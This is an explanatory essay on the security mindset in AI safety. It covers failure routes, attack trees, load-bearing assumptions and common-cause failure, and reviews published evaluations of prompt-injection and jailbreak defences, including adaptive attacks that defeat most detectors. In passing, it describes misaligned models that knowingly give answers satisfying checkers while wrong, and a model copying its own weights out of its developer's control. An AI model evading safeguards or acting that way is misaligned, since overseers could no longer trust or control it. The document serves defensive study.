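# Security mindset in AI safety: testing whether a safeguard blocks the real route to failure

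## What the security mindset is

The security mindset is the habit of asking how someone or something could make a system fail, and which assumptions the system's safety depends on. The phrase comes from computer security, and AI safety researchers have used it since at least 2017. The mindset is mostly a way of judging safeguards, since a safeguard can do exactly what its builders intended and still leave the likely route to harm open.

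Encrypted USB memory sticks provided an example in December 2009. The sticks scrambled their contents with AES-256, a cipher that nobody can break in practice, and were certified under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. The cipher worked as designed, but the Windows program that checked the owner's password had a flaw. The German security firm SySS found that after a successful login the program always sent the same string of characters, whatever the password and whichever stick of that type was used, according to Schneier on Security's *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* (2010). Anyone who could send that string could read the files without knowing the password or breaking the cipher. SySS could recover the files within seconds, and SanDisk, Verbatim and Kingston confirmed the flaw in a number of their certified models, as IEEE Spectrum's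 *FIPS 140-2 Certified Flash Drives Have Security Flaw* reported.

A failure route is the chain of steps that leads to a harm. Here the route was short: finding a stick, sending the string and reading the files. AI risk analysts often call a failure route a "risk pathway." *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a pathway into measurable steps from a hazard, such as something a model can do, to a concrete real-world harm, and assigns a number to each step.

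A safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure meant to prevent or reduce harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) also defines safeguards by their purpose, so calling a measure a safeguard doesn't show whether it works.

A threat model states who or what could cause harm, with what abilities, and by which routes. Usage varies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) avoids the phrase because it implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) treats a threat as one type of hazard, to be studied within a wider assessment of how a system could do harm. The words "or what" in the definition above allow for both points.

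Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, uses the term "security theatre" for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. In *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier (2009) gives the example of a guard in an office lobby who looks at visitors' photo ID, although nobody has explained what having a photo ID protects against. He also cites the National Guard troops who carried unloaded guns in US airports in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The memory sticks fit the term less well, because they would still have kept out a finder who did not know the trick.

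### Ants, SmartWater and mail that went nowhere

Schneier's essay *The Security Mindset* (2008) made the term familiar through the example of a toy ant farm. The box contained no ants, only a card on which the buyer wrote an address for the company to mail them to. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that you could get ants by mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send "a tube of live ants to anyone you tell them to."

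His second example is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier linked to one owner, who paints it on valuables to prove they are his. Schneier's first thought was to paint it on somebody else's valuables and then call the police. The liquid proves ownership only if nobody paints it on other people's belongings, and nothing about the liquid prevents that. A student on a University of Washington course that tries to teach this way of thinking got her car back from a dealership after a service by giving her last name, and wondered who else could collect a car that way.

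Ed Felten's reply, *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* (2008), published on a Princeton University blog, discusses cases like the unexpected ants, where an adversary can make something odd happen but nothing directly damaging. Felten called these harmless failures. He wrote that security people dislike them anyway because a clever adversary can combine several into a serious attack.

His example was the address donotreply@donotreply.com. Companies that wanted no answers to their automatic emails used it as the sender's address, though they did not own the domain. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Ain't Nobody's Business But My Own* (2008), which drew on a Washington Post story, the owner was Chet Faliszek, who had bought the domain in 2000 as a lark. People replied to the emails anyway, and mail servers bounced undeliverable messages back to the address, sometimes with the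 original text attached. Faliszek received customers' correspondence with Capital One and Merrill Lynch, as well as one bank's network diagrams and data on its vulnerabilities. Some senders shouted at him that the emails were marked private, a notice that had reassured them but had no effect on where the mail went.

Felten saw two ways to avoid the trouble. A company could think hard about what might arrive at the address and realise that some of it was dangerous, or it could decide that a stray address was bad practice and fix it without working out the consequences. "The first way protects you if you're clever; the second way always protects you," he wrote. "Always" is slightly too strong, because the second way helps only with failures that somebody has noticed, and one of Felten's readers suspected that the companies had never imagined a reply. Still, his argument is hard to fault here,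 since a company could easily fix the problem by using a donotreply address at its own domain.

### Why an opponent differs from an accident

Several of Schneier's readers objected that the security mindset was nothing special, because good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, answered that engineers mostly study failures nobody intends, such as too much sideways force on a building, a flood in the soil beneath it, or lightning on a power line, while security people study failures that somebody causes on purpose. Cahalan added that unintended failures are often far more likely, so in practice the engineer may be the better person to listen to.

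Schneier (2001) had made the same distinction earlier, in his foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering*. He wrote that a reliable program has to survive random errors, a problem he called "Murphy's computer", after Murphy's law. A secure program has to survive an intelligent adversary who wants it to fail at the worst moment, which he called "Satan's computer", using a phrase from Anderson and Roger Needham.

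A calculation in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* shows how large the difference can be. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote this dialogue in 2017 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. If a program takes in one kilobyte at a time, or about 8,000 bits, there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of these make the program do something its designer never intended, they are still only one in 10²³⁰⁰ of all inputs. Random use would almost certainly never expose the flaw, because a computer that received a billion random inputs every second for the present age of the universe would process about 4 × 10²⁶ of them, and the chance that even one would trigger the unintended behavior is around 10⁻²²⁷³.

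An attacker chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random. Someone who reads the code may notice that the programmer forgot to check for the end of a buffer, the stretch of memory set aside for incoming text. A string that is too long then spills into adjacent memory and overwrites the address the program jumps to next, so the attacker can replace it with an address they choose. They have used their knowledge of the program to find one of the bad inputs, so the other 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs hardly matter.

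Yudkowsky adds a refinement that is relevant to AI. He argues that the damage comes from search, meaning some systematic force that selects for particular outcomes and so pushes the system into states its designer never pictured. A human enemy is one such force, but there could be others. If the system has no bad states, the enemy's cleverness makes no difference.

This limits what a good record can prove. In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky describes teams that fix every bug found in ordinary testing, then ship the product with holes that appear only under attack. He thinks this is often the right choice for software that holds no money or valuable data and can injure nobody. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, gives a similar rule: evidence that a defence withstands random corruption is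 no evidence that it withstands an adaptive opponent, meaning a person or system that sees the safeguard and adjusts to it.

### Ordinary paranoia and the stored password

Yudkowsky describes the security mindset as a skill with two halves. The easier half, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining particular attacks, including strange ones, and blocking each one. The harder half is defending against mistakes in one's own reasoning. He explains the difference using the file where a computer stores its users' passwords.

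The simplest way for a computer to check passwords is to store them all in a file and compare what a user types with the stored password. An ordinary paranoid sees that an attacker might read the file and hides it in a specially protected part of the disk. The design now assumes that nobody will ever read that file. A belief that must be true for a safeguard to work is a load-bearing assumption, and this one failed in the early 1960s without an attacker. Morris and Thompson (1979) recall the accident, which happened on CTSS, a shared computer at MIT. One administrator was editing the password file while another edited the daily greeting. A software error swapped their temporary files, and the machine printed the password file on users' terminals as they logged in.

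The next idea is to encrypt the file. But the computer must decrypt it to check a login, so the key has to be somewhere on the machine, where an attacker can look for it. An engineer can hide the key in a different place, encrypt it with a second key, hide that one too, and go on until there are seven. The extra keys add little protection, because an attacker who has read the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can get the other six the same way. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one event that defeats several layers of protection at once. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of finding each key, independently of the rest, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million, but here the chances are not independent. Each new hiding place also adds code, which may itself contain the bug that exposes the disk.

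The better solution is to stop storing passwords. A one-way hash is a function that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. When a user chooses a password, the computer runs it through the function and keeps only the result. At each login, it does the same to whatever the user types and compares the two results. Someone who steals the file gets only hashes, and typing one into the login box fails because the computer hashes it again and the result does not match.

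Hashing the passwords removes the assumption that nobody can read the file, so the design no longer depends on how well the designer has hidden things. No state of the system turns the stored data back into a password, so an attacker cannot trick the system into entering one. The design still assumes that the hash function is one-way and that users choose passwords that are hard to guess, since a thief with the file can hash likely words and look for matches. Yudkowsky would therefore still stop people from reading the file, and he would add a salt, a random value mixed into each password before hashing, so that a thief has to attack every account separately.

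To Amber, a philanthropist in Yudkowsky's dialogue, this looks like a cleverer trick rather than a different kind of thinking. Coral, the security expert, concedes that the boundary may be fuzzy, and the dialogue does not really prove that there are two separate talents. That doesn't affect the contrast between the two designs. Seven hidden keys add places where the designer could be wrong, while the hash makes one of the designer's most likely mistakes much less harmful.

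Coral also suggests an exercise, but warns that it may not work. You write down why the system is safe, in plain factual statements that never mention success or failure, and then ask whether you believe them. "Nobody can guess the password" doesn't qualify, because it only restates the hope. A better story is that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (it is as hard to guess as a random pick from 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possibilities) and that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. Coral supports the second claim with three more: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and there are fewer than 300,000 simultaneous connections. Together these allow about 780 billion tries, which is within the limit. But they only cover guesses made through the login screen. The exercise is supposed to expose gaps like this one, where a thief who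 has copied the file of hashes can test guesses on other machines and the one-second rule doesn't apply.

### Three sources of failure in AI

Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue with AI in mind, and he gives one example from AI. He had proposed measuring how fast a growing AI system improves, in case it made a breakthrough overnight with nobody watching. The person he was talking to thought such rapid improvement was unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that the design should not depend on that guess. He suggested having the system suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer had checked it, so that its speed would not matter as long as the mechanism worked. The reasoning is the same as in the hash example. People dispute whether a habit formed against human attackers suits AI in general, and the answer depends partly on where the danger comes from.

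*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from AI about as capable as the most skilled people. It sorts the dangers by who, if anyone, is the adversary. In misuse, the adversary is the user, such as a hacker who gets a model to help attack critical infrastructure. Schneier had this kind of adversary in mind, a person who looks at the safeguard and tries something else.

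In misalignment, the model itself pursues its task in ways its developer did not want. Shah and colleagues say that such a model "knowingly" causes harm, for example by giving confident answers that satisfy human checkers when it has information that the answers are wrong. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include a bias learned in training and harm the model does not try to hide, so the word need not imply a plot. Even so, their second line of defence comes from computer security and treats the model as an untrusted insider.

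The third source is error. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line and cause a blackout because it lacked the information that the line needed maintenance. Nothing is searching for the weak point, so testing under realistic conditions is good evidence. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, so they leave mistakes out of their plan. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), however, warns that "mundane unreliability" could cause severe harm without any misalignment.

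The three can also combine. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned model that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) out of the developer's control. A safeguard built only against outside thieves would have the wrong threat model, because the theft starts with the model itself.

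## Six questions for testing a safeguard

In *Beyond Fear*, Schneier (2003) asks five questions about any security measure: what it protects, what the risks are, how well it reduces them, what new risks it creates, and what money, convenience or freedom people give up for it. Schneier thinks people often ignore the third question, even though it seems obvious. Answering it requires looking at how the measure interacts with everything around it, and six smaller questions make that easier. They don't cover what people give up for the measure, so a safeguard can pass all six and still not be worth having.

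### 1. Which step of which failure route does it interrupt?

Answering this requires drawing the routes first. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses a diagram that starts from the attacker's goal and branches into ways of reaching it. In its example, a burglar who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Each of these methods branches again. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which works only if the burglar is listening and the owner says the combination aloud.

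Some branches are alternatives, which Schneier calls OR nodes, and blocking one leaves the others open. Other branches are steps that the attacker must all complete, which he calls AND nodes, and blocking any one of them closes the route. For example, an owner who never says the combination aloud stops eavesdroppers from learning it that way, but a burglar with cutting tools can still open the safe.

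The analyst then gives each branch at the bottom of the tree a value, such as "possible", "impossible" or a price, and works upwards. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. In Schneier's made-up example of a safe, the only possible attacks are cutting it open and bribing someone who knows the combination. Picking the lock is already impossible, so a better lock would add no security.

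He found the same mistake in arguments about PGP, a program for encrypting email. Users worried about whether their keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. The attack tree for reading somebody's PGP mail has many branches far easier than breaking the encryption, such as recording what the person types, so a longer key blocks a route that no sensible attacker would take.

The tree also has to fit the attacker. Schneier notes that bored graduate students seldom resort to blackmail, while organised criminals may be willing to go to jail. A tree can also lack a branch because nobody thought of it, so he recommends asking other people to extend the tree, possibly over several months.

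The question also applies to AI models, because developers guard some uses much more heavily than others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports how long it took the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to jailbreak models in tests. Jailbreaking means wording requests so that a model gives help it should refuse. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, and getting other harmful content took ten minutes. Saying that the model has strong safeguards could therefore be true for biological misuse but badly misleading about other harmful content.

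### 2. Which route is easiest once it is in place?

Schneier tries out a countermeasure on his safe. For a burglar with no special equipment, the cheapest attack is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the burglar can switch to hiring thugs to make threats, which Schneier prices at $60,000. Because of this substitution, the countermeasure makes the cheapest attack only $40,000 more expensive, even though it adds $60,000 to the bribe.

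Strengthening a safeguard can achieve nothing if there is an easy way around it. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article on a website where Yudkowsky and others wrote about AI alignment, compares some defences to a gate a hundred metres high in the middle of a desert. Making the gate two hundred metres high doesn't help, because attackers would walk around it at either height.

The value of blocking a route depends on whether something is choosing among the routes. Three routes might have probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.02. If they are independent accidents, each number is the chance that the accident happens in a given period. The chance of at least one accident is one minus the chance that none happens, so P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) ≈ 0.49. If there is an opponent, each number is the chance that an attempt by that route succeeds. An opponent who gets one attempt and knows the odds will take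 the route most likely to succeed, so P = max pᵢ = 0.30.

| Change | Independent accidents | Opponent who picks the best route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.486 | 0.30 |
| Close the 0.02 route | 0.475 | 0.30 |
| Halve the 0.30 route | 0.375 | 0.25 |

Closing the smallest route makes accidents slightly rarer but doesn't change the opponent's chances. Halving the largest route, from 0.30 to 0.15, makes accidents rarer and also lowers the opponent's chances, but only from 0.30 to 0.25, because the opponent switches to the route at 0.25. Closing the largest route completely would also leave the opponent's chances at 0.25.

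*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) explains why the usual way of estimating risk goes wrong here. Probabilistic risk assessment was developed for nuclear reactors. The US Department of Homeland Security applied it to terrorism by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the damage if it does. But a terrorist, unlike a reactor, might read the assessment and act on it. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work. The attacks that the experts ranked as most likely then have no chance of happening.

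The estimates can mislead even if they stay secret. In another of their examples, attack A would succeed with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts its deaths to 100,000, or partly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. B is more likely to succeed, so a defender following a standard assessment would protect only against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, in which case the attacker turns to A. Defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000). Splitting the defence saves 576,000, of which 480,000 come from attacks by B (0.6 × 800,000) and 96,000 from attacks by A (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000).

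Their example also shows when the formula for an opponent fails. An attacker who must commit to one plan succeeds with probability 0.6, the larger of the two probabilities. One who can investigate B first succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, the same as the formula for accidents gives (1 − 0.4 × 0.7). So an opponent who can scout the routes, or try them one after another, does better than max pᵢ. In the example with three routes, that opponent would succeed with probability 0.486, and closing the smallest route would help a little after all.

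Records of past attacks can be just as misleading. In a history invented by Brown and Cox, 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B, but elite attackers had carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary attackers nearly all of the B attacks. Within each group, B worked about twice as often as A. Elite attackers succeeded in 91% of their B attacks, though they made only 11, and in 50% of their A attacks. Ordinary attackers succeeded in 10% of their B attacks and 5% of their A attacks. A defender who looked only at the overall rates would strengthen the defences against A, which would push both groups towards B, the more effective attack.

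Researchers have measured substitution among real hijackers, but the numbers in this paper are all invented. They prove that the method can fail but don't measure how often it does. Ezell, whose work the paper criticised, complained that it only repackaged limitations his team had already identified. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that he had refuted none of their substantive points.

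Substitution can happen without an adversary. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how it could happen inside an AI system that searches for whatever best meets its goal. If the programmers penalise an action the search favours, the next-best action may be a very similar one that just escapes the penalty. In a hypothetical example, an AI with the goal of making people happy becomes more capable and starts planning to give them heroin. When the programmers penalise heroin, it switches to cocaine. When they penalise every drug on the official schedule, it starts planning research into a new one. When they penalise forcible drugging by machines, it plans to pay humans to do it.

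The argument applies only when the system is searching for actions that score well, the setting is too complicated for anyone to list every action close to the forbidden one, and the programmers have failed to specify exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square would work because a programmer can check all the other squares. In most real settings, nobody can check every alternative, so the article favours listing what an AI may do over listing what it may not.

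Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that he accepted the reasoning but doubted it mattered much. He didn't expect anyone to build an AI by maximising something and patching the bad results, because that approach looked so hopeless to him. Yudkowsky suspected that more promising designs would turn out to do the same kind of search once somebody worked out the details.

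In *Security Mindset*, a post on lessons for AI from two decades of software security, a professional tester recalls a client whose website had a flaw that let outsiders run their own code in visitors' browsers. The tester reported it every year, and each time the client wrote a more complicated filter to catch the latest example but left the flaw in place. The tester still defends keeping lists of known attacks, because it took the industry many examples to see what a proper fix looked like.

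### 3. Does it hold against an opponent who knows it?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the rule that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a design can be kept secret, but its security should not depend on that secrecy, because a leaked design is harder to replace than a leaked key. Schneier calls secrecy brittle. In his experience, people who won't disclose the details of a security system are usually embarrassed by them.

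A defence called MELON shows how much it can help to keep a safeguard's design secret. MELON protects AI agents, models that can take actions such as sending email, against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the agent will read. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless hidden task. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the material it read probably caused that action. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when they used no knowledge of how it worked, and 95% of the time when they used full knowledge. Secrecy therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but most attacks still succeeded.

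They also tested eleven other published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but had measured them with fixed collections of old attacks or with general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the defence.

Researchers had met this problem before with image classifiers, which can mistake one object for another after small, deliberate changes to a picture. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that published defences against such changes gave a false sense of security, and Tramèr and colleagues broke another set in 2020. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) credits Tramèr and colleagues with establishing that a test needs an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. According to Nasr and colleagues,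 researchers forgot this when they moved to language models.

Their own attackers proposed an attack, checked how well it worked, revised it and tried again. Some were programs, including language models that learned from their scores. The others were more than 500 people in an online competition.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
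| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 95% |

Fixed attacks had beaten MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time. The rows come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which defence is best. They also don't show how much computing power an attack needs, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of it to find out whether each defence could be broken at all.

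Later tests found the same gap. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defences that did best on fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones, though this was on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine setups for keeping secrets in a model's instructions. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary program code to check each reply before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, a leaked secret is unusually easy to check for, and no such simple check exists for a harm like bad advice.

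Progent, another defence that works outside the model, checks each action an agent tries to take against a set of permissions, so it can block a harmful action even when a planted instruction has fooled the model. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found that it cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they designed with Progent in mind did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. However, they tested only one small model and one type of attack, and they concede that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Their company also sells security tools of this kind. The agent completed fewer tasks under attack with Progent than without protection (27% compared with 45%).

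Detectors can also do much better than those in the table. Anthropic guards its models with classifiers, which are smaller models that look for requests and answers about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) paid people to look for a universal jailbreak, one technique that works on most of the dangerous questions in a set. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in an earlier version in 695,000 attempts, and two in 226,000 attempts on a redesign that reads each answer together with the question. The rate roughly halved, although an estimate based on two cases is uncertain. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody got all eight target questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. The system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. But outside the bounty programme, experts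 using automated tools and a lot of effort found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version.

A claim that a safeguard held therefore needs to include how much money or effort it would take to break it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, gives such estimates for four leading models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both broke, and the cost varied more than a hundredfold. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, so that model can be broken, though it is expensive to do so. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak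 two models released six months apart, and says the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Quoting only the first figure would be very misleading. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The actual figure is lower, which suggests that some tasks are much harder to attack than others.

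The strength of the attacker can change the answer even if the safeguard stays the same. By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public contest between human attackers worked on recent Gemini models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models against a team of 16 cooperating AI agents in 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 when the attackers ran on older Gemini models and had 150 attempts. When they ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, it resisted in 87, and in 66 when they had up to 320 attempts. A developer who had tested it only against attackers running on older Gemini models would have missed these failures. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, resisted in one scenario each. These figures are not rates of real damage, because the researchers had switched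 off the protections that Google puts around Gemini, and the attackers' goal in each scenario was to make the model take one specific, non-malicious action unrelated to the user's request.

### 4. What must be true for it to work?

This question comes from Arbital's *Flag the load-bearing premises*. Suppose a critic says that a safety plan will fail because of some problem, and the planner gives two reasons why the problem won't arise. The plan now depends on those reasons, so the planner should point them out so that other people can dispute them, especially if many would doubt them.

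*AI safety mindset* describes a password system whose builder proves mathematically that the program can only ever answer "Yep" or "Nope", then locks the machine in a fortress, in a room that takes twelve keys to open. A cryptographer points out that the program compares passwords one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess with a correct first character takes slightly longer to fail, so someone who times enough replies can work out the password. The proof was sound, but it covered only what the replies contain. The system was safe only if nothing else about the replies, such as their timing, varied with the password, and the builder had never written that assumption down. Once someone does, the fairly simple fix is to make every wrong answer take the same time.

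Defences for AI agents also depend on assumptions that, if false, make them fail. Many defences that work outside the model label text as trusted or untrusted, and let only trusted text authorise important actions. Nearly all of them trust whatever the user types. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a user can be tricked into pasting in text an attacker wrote, which the defence then wrongly labels as trusted.

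Listing a plan's assumptions can make the plan look less likely to work than it is. If a plan has ten assumptions, each 90% likely, multiplying them gives only a 35% chance of success. Arbital warns against this reasoning, which it calls the Multiple-Stage Fallacy. The assumptions may not be independent, and the claim that the plan will fail also has assumptions, which nobody has listed. The list is better used to find weak points. A safety case sets out the assumptions as a structured argument, and critics can then attach a defeater, or specific doubt, to each one.

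### 5. Could one cause defeat every layer?

Developers often answer doubts about one safeguard by adding others. Suppose three layers each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose half of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that occurs 5% of the time and defeats every layer at once. All three then fail together about 5% of the time, or fifty times as often. Adding a fourth layer would cut the risk by a factor of ten if the failures were independent, but would hardly change it if the new layer had the same weakness.

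The seven hidden password keys had this problem, because one way of reading the disk exposed all of them. Stacked AI detectors may have it too. Nasr and colleagues got past the model and every detector they tested, even with several guardrails combined. The detectors they could inspect were all small language models trained on similar collections of known attacks, so it isn't surprising that the same wording got past more than one. Even if two layers fail independently on ordinary traffic, an attacker can search for the rare input that gets past both.

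*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) therefore argues for detectors that work by different mechanisms, so that an attacker has to satisfy several unrelated conditions at once. It cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat each of the eight defences tested more than half the time, and suggests that modest improvements to a single detector usually leave it about as easy to evade. Anthropic's newer system goes some way towards combining different mechanisms. One of its detectors reads text, and another, called a probe, reads the internal activity of the model writing the answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two picked up partly different signals and worked better together. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that they fail independently. Only a count of the attacks that beat both would show how much their failures overlap.

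An added layer can even make things worse. The German Enigma cipher machine scrambled letters with a set of rotating wheels. Its designers added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels to be scrambled again. According to Arbital, this made the cipher more complicated but easier to break, because no letter could be encrypted as itself, which codebreakers exploited heavily.

### 6. What observation would show that it fails, and has anyone looked?

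A safeguard may have no recorded failures only because nobody has tried to break it. Schneier warns that "anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break", and he asks designers to show what they have broken before he trusts their judgement. The Arbital article explains that a bridge builder needs to find one design that stands up, whereas a security designer needs a design that withstands every attack. The failure of all the attacks so far is evidence that the next one will fail, but not proof. The article recommends presuming that any new scheme is flawed until it has survived a sustained attempt to break it.

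The attempt has to be one that could have succeeded without the safeguard. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent in three simulated workplaces. In one of them, the attacks never succeeded with or without Progent, because the small model they used didn't follow the planted instructions when the user had asked it only to read and summarise something. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that this third of the test could not have shown whether Progent worked. They also complain that most defences outside the model had been tested only against fixed attacks, so a good score showed resistance to a known list but was easily mistaken for resistance to attackers.

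Even a large number of failed attacks is limited evidence, because real attackers don't choose their attacks at random. If 15,000 attacks were a random sample of those still to come, zero leaks would mean, with 95% confidence, a true leak rate below about 0.02%. The result is still useful because the same attacker broke the other defences in that study, so at least one opponent was capable of finding an easy hole.

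A developer can also pay people to find flaws. *Security Mindset*, written by a tester who used to ask software teams to imagine at least three ways of misusing every new feature, recommends bounties for flaws in AI safety too, starting small and growing. If nobody claimed a very large bounty, that would be some evidence that there are no flaws to find. The tester guesses that few complex programs could go a year without a payout if the prize were a million dollars. Bounties suit failures that somebody can demonstrate safely and a developer can then repair. If the first failure could be a catastrophe, the developer needs to decide in advance what smaller event would serve as a warning.

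## Airport metal detectors and password rules

Airport metal detectors make a good first case for the six questions because researchers have had decades to measure what they achieved. Password rules, such as requiring a capital letter, a digit and a symbol, are just as familiar, but US government guidelines now forbid many of them.

### The fall in hijackings

Hijacking used to be common. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, collected records of 1,101 attempts between 1931 and 2003. Hijackers made 39 attempts on flights from US airports in 1969 and 64 on flights from other countries in 1970. Many wanted to get to Cuba. Others wanted money, especially after November 1971, when a man calling himself D.B. Cooper extorted $200,000, parachuted out of the plane and disappeared.

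US airports installed metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports in most other countries gradually followed. The detectors block one step in a hijacking, which is carrying a gun or another metal weapon on board. There were only two hijacking attempts on flights from US airports that year. Some later years had more, including 1983 with 21, but there were none from 1992 to 1999.

Landes, in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, notes that the authorities caught every hijacker between 1973 and 1976. He estimated that if there had been no compulsory screening in those years and the chance of getting caught had stayed at its 1972 level, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings than the 11 that took place.

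The detectors can't take all the credit. On 3 February 1973 the United States and Cuba each agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial, and two days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required a police officer at every passenger checkpoint. The three measures came so close together that Dugan and colleagues had to treat them as one. They modelled the number of days between one attempt and the next, allowing for the long-term trend, earlier policies and recent hijackings. Their coefficients convert into these changes in the rate of new attempts:

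| Hijacking attempts | Change after the measures of early 1973 |
|---|---|
| All | 61% lower |
| On flights from US airports | 80% lower |
| On flights from other countries | 48% lower |
| Diverted to Cuba | 62% lower |
| By people who were not terrorists | 63% lower |
| By terrorists | 47% lower, but not statistically significant |

Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures reduced hijackings by ordinary criminals but not by terrorists. The last row is weak evidence for the claim about terrorists, because the sample included only 123 terrorist hijackings and the result is compatible with anything from a 77% fall to a 17% rise. The difference between terrorists and other hijackers could also easily be due to chance. The measures may have deterred terrorists nearly as well as other hijackers, or hardly at all.

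Hijackings also became less likely to succeed. On a typical flight from a US airport, a hijacker's chance of reaching the destination and avoiding immediate arrest or death fell from 30% to 5%. This probably prevented some copycat hijackings. Dugan and colleagues found that attempts became more frequent after a run of successful hijackings, and they cite an earlier estimate by Holden that each successful hijacking for money in the United States led to two more attempts on average.

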